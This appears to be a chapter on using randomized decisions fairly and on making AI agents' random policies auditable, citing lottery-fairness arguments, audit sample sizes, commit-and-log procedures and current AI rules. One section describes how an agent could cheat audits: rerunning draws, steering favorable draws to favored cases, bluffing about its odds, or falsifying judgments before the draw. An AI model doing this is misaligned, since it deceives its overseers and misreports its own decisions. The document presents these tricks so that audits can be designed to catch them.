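When somebody has to lose, fairness may require choosing by chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue this for goods such as jobs, benefits and medicines. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a good because of need, merit or desert. Giving a kidney outright to one of two equally deserving patients overrides the other's claim, while a lottery respects both claims by giving each patient a chance. Broome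 adds that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so the odds should rise with the strength of the claim.

Their other argument is that predictions are too uncertain to justify always choosing the top scorers. In Swiss data on unemployed people, Jain and colleagues used models to pick the quarter most likely to stay out of work for a year, and only 63.3 percent of those picked did. When many organizations share a model, they also make the same mistakes about the same people. If four employers each accept the same quarter of applicants, all four reject the other three-quarters. If all the applicants have equal claims and each employer holds a separate lottery for the same number of places, only 32 percent get nothing.

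The loss in accuracy can be small if the lottery covers only the people near the cut-off. In the Swiss example, half the places went to the top 12.5 percent of scorers, and a lottery among the next 25 percent filled the rest. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed fell by only 0.8 percentage points. In a simulation with three or more organizations, a similar lottery reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 percent, with a loss of about 2 points.

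Brad Hooker objects that a lottery weighted by claims can produce a grossly unfair result. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a kidney that would give one patient a 99 percent chance of survival and another a 1 percent chance. If the second patient wins the draw, the first has a serious complaint. Compared with giving the kidney to the patient with the better chance, this lottery lowers the average chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points, the same as a lottery between patients with chances of 51 and 49 percent. The objection is therefore to the unfair result, not to the lower average chance of survival, and it stands even if that result is unlikely. Jain and colleagues accept that an allocator may settle such clear cases without a draw.

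Research funders face a similar problem. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that several, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, draw at random among all proposals above a minimum standard. This can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one that gets funded. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) recommends that the chance of funding rise linearly with the score until it reaches 100 percent. For example, the chance might be zero at a score of 4 and rise by 2.5 percentage points with each tenth of a point, so that a proposal scoring 8 is certain to be funded. With a fixed cut-off at 6, the chance would jump from zero to 100 percent between 5.9 and 6.

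Some critics would use lotteries only to break exact ties, and others think a lottery has no advantage over any other arbitrary choice. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh, 2025) defends lotteries against both objections, focusing on arbitrary, highly standardized cut-offs. The second objection is weaker for a series of decisions than for a single one. If every employer uses the same arbitrary cut-off, the same people are rejected each time, whereas separate lotteries would spread the rejections among applicants.

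The fairness argument doesn't apply to every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant's case separately rather than weigh competing claims to something scarce. For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to most sanctions by agents, including the closed account. A supplier can defend that draw as a deterrent, but not as fair to the customer who loses it.

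### An excuse that fits every outcome

When an agent chooses its acts at random, any act with a nonzero probability is consistent with its policy. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official announces tails, nobody can show that the result is improper. Similarly, a supplier that wants to drop a customer could close the account after one offence and truthfully say that its policy gave this a 3 percent chance. Conversely, others may mistake a random act for a deliberate one, as opponents did with the accidents in Payne's nuclear games.

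An agent can cheat even when it really does make draws. It can rerun the program until it gets the result it wants, which takes 100 runs on average for a 1 percent outcome and almost no time on a computer. It can also make honest draws first and then decide which case gets which result. Suppose an agent has ten requests to answer and has drawn three acceptances. If it gives all three to its favorites, its acceptance rate still matches the draws, so checking the rate won't expose it.

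### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose an agent declares that it forgives one defection in three, but really forgives one in five. An auditor who sees only its choices must compare the observed rate with the declared one. The usual standards are 5 percent significance, meaning that an honest agent fails the test 5 percent of the time, and 80 percent power, meaning that this dishonest agent fails it 80 percent of the time. If *p* is the declared rate and *r* the true one, the number of decisions needed is approximately

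[(1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*r*(1 − *r*))) / (*p* − *r*)]²

The numerator is 0.92 + 0.34 = 1.26 and the denominator is 0.133, so the ratio is 9.45 and its square is about 90. Out of 90 defections, an honest agent forgives 30 on average and the dishonest one 18. The auditor objects if the agent forgives 21 or fewer, or 39 or more.

| Declared rate | True rate | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/7 | 1/2 | 38 |
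| 1/3 | 1/5 | 90 |
| 3% | 6% | 320 |
| 1/3 | 3/10 | 1,540 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |

Only decisions that call for a random draw help an observer check the declared odds. If a partner defects in one round in 100, collecting 90 defections takes 9,000 rounds. If a customer exceeds its limit twice a month, the 320 offences needed to expose a supplier that closes accounts twice as often as declared would take more than 13 years. The supplier could combine many customers' records to reach 320 sooner, but that would hide any favoritism between them. A bluff is also hard to detect. If the supplier declares a 3 percent chance of closure but never closes an account, an observer needs to see 99 offences before the probability of no closures under the declared policy falls below 5 percent.

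An auditor needs to check rare choices one draw at a time. If the odds, the seed and the situation are on record, the auditor can recompute a single decision, and one mismatch shows that the agent departed from its policy. For common choices, this is also faster than comparing how often the agent makes them with the stated odds. Suppose an agent is meant to forgive one time in three but forgives only one time in five. It must then falsify at least two decisions in 15 on average. An auditor who recomputes 12 decisions picked at random has an 82 percent chance of finding at least one of the falsified ones, and will not accuse an honest agent because of an unlucky run of draws.

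Recomputing the draw can't reveal a false judgment made before it. An agent that wants to retaliate more often could draw honestly but record some ordinary delays as defections, so someone also has to review a sample of those judgments.

### Making a random policy answerable

Kroll and colleagues propose that systems publish evidence of their rules before they act and evidence of each decision afterward. For an agent that acts by chance, this leads to the following procedure:

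1. Write down which situations call for a draw, what the odds are, and why. If opponents must not know the odds, publish only a hash of the document, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody changed it.
2. Remove any action that the operator wouldn't defend if it came up the first time. A low probability is not enough. A milder action taken every time, such as the brief suspension discussed earlier, can often serve instead.
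3. Record the model's judgment of the situation and give the decision a fixed identifier before making the draw.
4. Draw outside the model. Compute the seed from the identifier, a secret value that the operator committed to earlier, and a value that the operator doesn't control.
5. Log the version of the policy, the judgment, the odds, the number drawn and the act. Keep the log where the agent can't edit it.
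6. Name a person who answers for the distribution.

The third and fourth steps prevent an agent from matching convenient results to favored cases, because each identifier leads to only one number. They also make repeated runs useless. The cryptographic coin toss and the public beacon described earlier can supply the outside value. It also matters who controls the drawing machine. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of a US lottery association who was convicted of installing software on the drawing computer and using that software to buy winning tickets.

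The named person has to explain why the agent draws at all and why the odds are 3 percent rather than 1 percent. "The draw came out that way" explains one act but doesn't justify the policy behind it. If the agent didn't follow the draw, whoever runs the system has to answer for that.

Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 US residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks its favorites, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the visas were rewards for secretly helping the United States. Programming errors also led to incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

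In the redesigned lottery, the State Department would commit in advance to its program and its list of applications, and take part of the seed from a public ceremony. It would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which would show, without revealing the applicants' names, that the program had produced the announced winners from those applications. The department would find it harder to prove that it hadn't added fake applicants and kept their places for people it favored.

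These methods can show that an operator followed its policy, but not that the policy is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim 2017), a response to their article, argues that bias often comes from society rather than the code, so randomization can't guarantee a fair result. A properly run lottery among applicants is still biased if prejudiced screening decided who could enter, so auditors need to examine the outcomes as well as the draws.

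### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act has no specific rule on deliberate randomness, but its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, affect how operators can use randomization. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to include a seed or a draw, but without these they can't show why two similar applicants got different answers. Six months may also be too short, because an audit of 90 draws would need nine months of logs from an agent that makes ten draws a month.

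The Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. But overriding a draw changes the odds. If a supplier declares a 3 percent chance of closing an account and a manager cancels half the closures, the true chance is 1.5 percent, below the 2 percent needed to deter the customer in the earlier example. The overseer should therefore exclude unsuitable cases before the draw where possible. The operator should log each later override with its reason and report the resulting rate.

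These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous weapons and aims to make failures less likely and less serious. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Commanders and operators must also act with appropriate care and within the law of war, as Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

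As of early December, the 2023 version appeared to be still in force and its replacement overdue. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that.

Like the AI Act, the directive has no specific rule on deliberate randomness, but its requirement of human judgment is easier to reconcile with some random choices than with others. Kroll and colleagues cite software that used game theory to randomize police patrols at Los Angeles airport. A commander could similarly approve a list of patrol times and let software pick from it at random, since every time on the list would be acceptable. Letting a weapon fire at random with a 1 percent probability is much harder to justify, because the commander would have approved the odds without judging whether that particular target was lawful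 at that moment.
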